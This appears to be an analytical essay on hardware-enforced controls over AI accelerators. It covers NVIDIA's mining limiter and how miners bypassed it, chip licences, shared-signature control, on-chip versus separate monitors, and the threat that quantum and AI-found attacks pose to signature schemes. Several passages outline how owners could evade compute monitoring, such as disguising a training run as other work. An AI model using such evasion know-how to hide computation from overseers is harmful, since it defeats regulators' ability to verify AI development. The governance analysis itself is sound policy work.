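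The mistake did not remove the limit entirely. NVIDIA said the driver lifted it in "some configurations", and Smith reports that other checks still worked, including one on the width of the card's connection to the computer. The driver also ran only on Windows, and industrial miners preferred Linux.

In April, NVIDIA released driver 466.27 and made it the minimum for cards shipped from mid-May, but cards already sold could keep using the faulty driver. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, guesses that the company burned a fuse or two in the new cards so that they would reject older firmware, which would let them reject older drivers. NVIDIA develops several driver series side by side, so 466.27 had a lower number than the faulty driver even though it was newer. A counter that compared only the two numbers would have accepted the faulty driver as an upgrade.

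Miners also worked to defeat the limiter itself. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* reports that one program recovered up to 70 per cent of a card's Ethereum mining speed, and another used the remaining 30 per cent to mine a second currency at the same time. In May 2022 the company NiceHash restored full speed. Four months later Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining, and in October NVIDIA removed the limit. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) reports a test in which one card's speed on a similar currency rose from 75 million to over 103 million hashes a second.

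Of these episodes, mining two currencies at once poses the hardest problem for designers of AI rules. The limiter still slowed Ethereum mining, but the owner got the card's full value by also giving it work the rule did not cover. An AI developer might similarly disguise a training run as a climate simulation. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against owners who disguise their work.

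NVIDIA had strong reasons to protect its limiter, but within weeks it accidentally signed software that disabled part of it. The stakes were low, and NVIDIA never claimed that the limiter could resist a state, but a regulator that signs firmware for several generations of accelerators could make the same mistake.

### When stopping does harm

Stopping the robot arm is usually safe. But if the arm is holding a casting when the limiter cuts the power, it needs a brake that engages without electricity, or the casting will fall. If the arm has pinned someone, it has to be able to release them.

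NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* lists medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars among the machines that contain its GPUs. The company uses these examples to oppose compulsory off-switches, but they also matter to anyone designing one, because a switch could disable equipment that people's safety depends on.

Suppose a hospital analyses scans on accelerator chips that work only with a current licence. Each licence lasts seven days, and each chip fetches a new one every day. On Friday the licence server fails. Every chip that renewed on schedule has between six and seven days left, so the hospital notices nothing if engineers repair the server by Wednesday. If each licence lasted 25 hours, some chips would stop within about an hour.

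In general, if a licence lasts *T* days and the chip renews it every *R* days, the chip can survive an outage of at least

*T* − *R* days

but an owner whom the regulator has decided to cut off can keep working for up to *T* days. Lengthening *T* protects the hospital and gives the cheat more time. Renewing more often helps the hospital without helping the cheat, but can never raise the tolerance above *T*.

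When the licence runs out, the chip could refuse new jobs but finish the current one. For a radar that has to track aircraft in real time, slowing the chip to 1 per cent of normal speed, as in RAND's licensing scheme, would be little better than stopping it. A hospital might need an emergency override that keeps the chip running for another two days and burns a fuse as a record, so that the regulator can later ask why staff used it. A dishonest owner could also use an override to gain two days, so the regulator would want to limit overrides to the few places where stopping is dangerous.

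### Who may switch off a chip after its sale

A government that controls exports loses most of its power over a chip once it is sold. Location checks, which the Chip Security Act would encourage, can show that a chip has gone missing but cannot stop anyone from using it. A chip that needs a licence to run becomes useless to a smuggler when the licence expires. Baker and colleagues add that chips of this kind would also work against secret data centres, whereas signed records would not, because an owner who hides a data centre does not submit its records.

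NVIDIA argues that a built-in switch is a permanent flaw and a single point of failure that would attract hackers. It compares including one to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It also cites the Clipper chip of 1993, an American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws.

In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over the H20, an AI chip the company sold there. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator as saying that American AI experts had "revealed" that NVIDIA's chips could track their location and shut down remotely. NVIDIA published a denial in English and Chinese, and in the same statement urged American policymakers to drop proposals for tracking or disabling chips (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches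 in GPUs*).

NVIDIA has a commercial interest in reassuring Chinese customers, and it treats a licence requirement that the seller announces as if it were a secret backdoor that deceives the buyer. An offline licence also needs no remote connection that a hacker could use. NVIDIA accepts optional features that the user controls, but its own mining limiter was neither optional nor under the user's control. The objection about a single point of failure still holds, because anyone who stole the key that signs licences could unlock every chip, and anyone who destroyed it could eventually stop them all.

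The sovereignty objection remains even if nobody tampers with the hardware. A country whose hospitals and armed forces rely on licensed chips depends on whoever issues the licences, and the issuer could withhold them over a trade dispute unrelated to AI safety.

Shared control is the usual answer. If *k* of *n* parties must sign each licence, any group of

*n* − *k* + 1

parties can block it by refusing. With five parties and a requirement for all five signatures, one hostile government can shut down everyone's chips. If two signatures are enough, it takes four governments to block a licence, but a cheat needs only one ally.

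*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a version for two rival blocs. Each bloc designs and makes its own guarantee processor, and every device contains one from each bloc. If their outputs differ, the device locks. Nested enclosures made by different blocs would protect the circuit that compares the outputs. According to the proposal, doubling the equipment might raise the cost of the protection from 5 to 10 per cent.

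As with guarantee processors from several manufacturers, neither bloc could use a hidden flaw to approve a forbidden job alone, but either could lock the other's devices by deliberately setting its own processor to withhold approval. Stopping a device only when both processors signal a stop would prevent that abuse, but it would also let each bloc protect its own violations. The proposal therefore includes a baseline set of rules to fall back on, which it compares to a bill of rights.

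Baker and colleagues describe a way to give up the veto. The owner's country would approve its own licences on a small number of known chips, and the other side would monitor everything those chips sent and received. Anyone running a secret data centre would then have to reveal it by asking for licences, and no foreign government could switch it off. An attacker could still sabotage the approving chips, so the owner would keep spares in secure places. This arrangement seems better for states that mainly want to know whether others are cheating, but it does not help a government that wants to stop a smuggler.

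### Checks on the AI chip or beside it

Engineers also disagree about where to put checks. Baker and colleagues think security features on AI chips will probably have irreparable design flaws that let owners bypass them, unless someone makes a major effort, which could include replacing millions of chips. They calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

The main problem with an on-chip check is that it shares a chip with the work it is checking. Making the check more secure may slow the chip down or delay its release, and customers pay for speed. The chip's designer and manufacturer may also be in a country the inspectors don't trust. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's technologies for protected computing and roots of trust.

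One option is for inspectors to add separate devices to existing data centres. Network taps would copy a random sample of the data passing between chips. Physical sensors would record measurements such as power use, which inspectors would compare with what the declared work should have needed.

| | Check on the AI chip | Network taps | Physical sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it observes | The chip's code and data | Data passing between chips | Power use, heat and radio emissions |
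| Use with existing chips | Possible if their security is good enough | Possible for some versions | Possible |
| Largest cost | Replacing chips that turn out to be flawed | Redesigning network hardware so that taps see all the traffic | Making and installing up to one sensor per chip |
| Main limitation | Nobody may be able to repair a flaw | Useless on encrypted traffic unless the inspectors have the key | Too imprecise to detect small violations |

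Supporters of on-chip checks can reply that separate devices detect too little, and Baker and colleagues accept this point. A tap or sensor has to infer the computation that an on-chip check can observe directly, so an owner can hide a small violation within the margin of error. The encrypted links between NVIDIA's newer GPUs would also prevent a tap from reading the traffic.

Separate devices can have flaws too. One expert told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken every hardware security module they had got hold of. If an on-chip feature is good enough, a firmware update could activate it without anyone installing millions of sensors. With embedded off-switches, Petrie tries to answer the security objection itself.

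The two camps' positions overlap. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also argues that existing commercial designs are likely to have important security weaknesses, and it recommends an open design that rival states develop together. Baker and colleagues class that proposal's guarantee processor as a kind of network tap. Ansari would adapt the counters already in AI chips for domestic rules, where cloud providers mostly cooperate, and use enclosed guarantee processors where the stakes are higher. Baker and colleagues have the stronger case for chips already in data centres, because it costs inspectors far less to replace a flawed sensor than a flawed accelerator. On-chip checks are more attractive for chips not yet designed.

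### Fixed logic and updatable logic

A separate device only postpones the question of whether anyone should be able to change the safety controls. If nobody can change the device's logic, nobody can repair a mistake in it, but any way of changing the logic might also be used by the wrong person.

Both outcomes are possible with the robot limiter. If the firm had built version 7 permanently into silicon, the minus-sign flaw would have remained until a technician replaced the chip. Because the firm can update the limiter, a careless employee or a thief with the signing key could install a version with no limit.

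The firm can reduce the damage from a malicious update by making only part of the logic permanent. Suppose it builds a ceiling of 500 millimetres a second into the silicon and leaves the working limit of 250 adjustable below it. A malicious update could then at most double the arm's speed. However, the firm could never sell the arm for work that needs 600, and any mistake in the ceiling circuit would be permanent. A permanent ceiling works well for speed because the speed that endangers a human body will not change, but a ceiling on computation would be much harder to choose because the dangerous size of a training run changes over time.

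The circuit or code that checks signatures on updates is the hardest part to leave adjustable safely, since anyone who could change it could then change everything else. Designers therefore usually make it permanent, along with the rest of the boot ROM. This commits the hardware to a particular signature method, which may not stay secure.

### When a signature method gets weaker

The most common signature methods today are RSA and elliptic-curve signatures. A large enough quantum computer could calculate the private key for either from the public key. An attacker who did this once could forge updates for every chip that trusts that key, without physical access to any of them. The main version of embedded off-switches uses elliptic-curve signatures, so it has the same weakness.

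No existing quantum computer can break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key. Broughton, Bergamaschi and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that one with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could do so in minutes. Google's best processor has 105, according to Physics World, which adds that Google's researchers warn against expecting steady, predictable progress. Google is working to a 2029 timeline for its own move to quantum-resistant methods, according to Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*. A robot arm bought this year will probably still be in use after 2029.

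Ordinary computers are also getting better at breaking keys, though they are much further from breaking the ones in use. In September 2026 the engineer Eric Lu factored RSA-260, an 862-bit number of the kind used in RSA keys. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) puts the cost at about $414,000 and says that Lu used a known method, which AI coding agents helped speed up on GPUs. RSA keys in use have at least about 2,000 bits, and Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* describes quantum computers as the more likely threat to them.

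Switching to a quantum-resistant method brings a different risk, because most of these methods are newer and fewer people have tried to break them. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard for quantum-resistant signatures and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic published an attack on HAWK that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher working with the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

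HAWK hides a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and its security depends on how hard the grid is to recognise. The model found a symmetry in the grid that makes recognising it much faster. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the expected work fell by a factor of about 67 million, from 2^64 steps to 2^38. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but users would have to double the key size to regain the expected security. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, according to The Hacker News (2026).

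The attack on HAWK does not affect the signature methods that the American standards agency has already approved, so the withdrawal does not mean that AI can now break signatures in general. Nobody had deployed HAWK. Léo Ducas, one of its designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that a human reached similar results later the same week. He says HAWK can still be used securely, but not efficiently enough to compete.

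HAWK was also a sound design that rested on a false assumption. Cryptography Engineering's *Summary of the HAWK attack* explains that HAWK's security proof was correct. The proof showed that forging a signature was as hard as solving a certain puzzle, but the puzzle turned out to be easier than everyone had thought. A chip with HAWK built into its boot ROM would have kept checking signatures exactly as designed. Doubling the key size might not have been possible if the circuit had room only for the original keys.

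On 30 November 2026, CoinGape's *Anthropic's Claude-Found Cryptography Breakthrough Won't Affect RSA, Says Nadim Kobeissi* reported that Anthropic was about to publish another result, probably a theoretical one about lattices. That is thin evidence of a new weakness, but several approved quantum-resistant methods use lattices, so a designer choosing a method for the next twenty years should not assume that these will stay secure.

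The robot firm could avoid relying on any one signature method by building two unrelated ones into the boot ROM and requiring both signatures on every file, so that a forger would have to break both. One could use lattices and the other only a hash function, which makes the signatures large but needs no mathematical assumption beyond that function's security. The second check takes more silicon and start-up time, and each extra circuit could contain a permanent mistake.

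The firm could instead keep a small permanent check and let a signed update replace the method used for everything after it. It would have to send that update while the old method was still secure, because once someone can forge the old signatures, a chip cannot distinguish the firm's new method from an attacker's. If an arm had been offline in a workshop since before the change, a technician would then need to bring a new chip, because the old one could no longer reliably verify any file the technician loaded.
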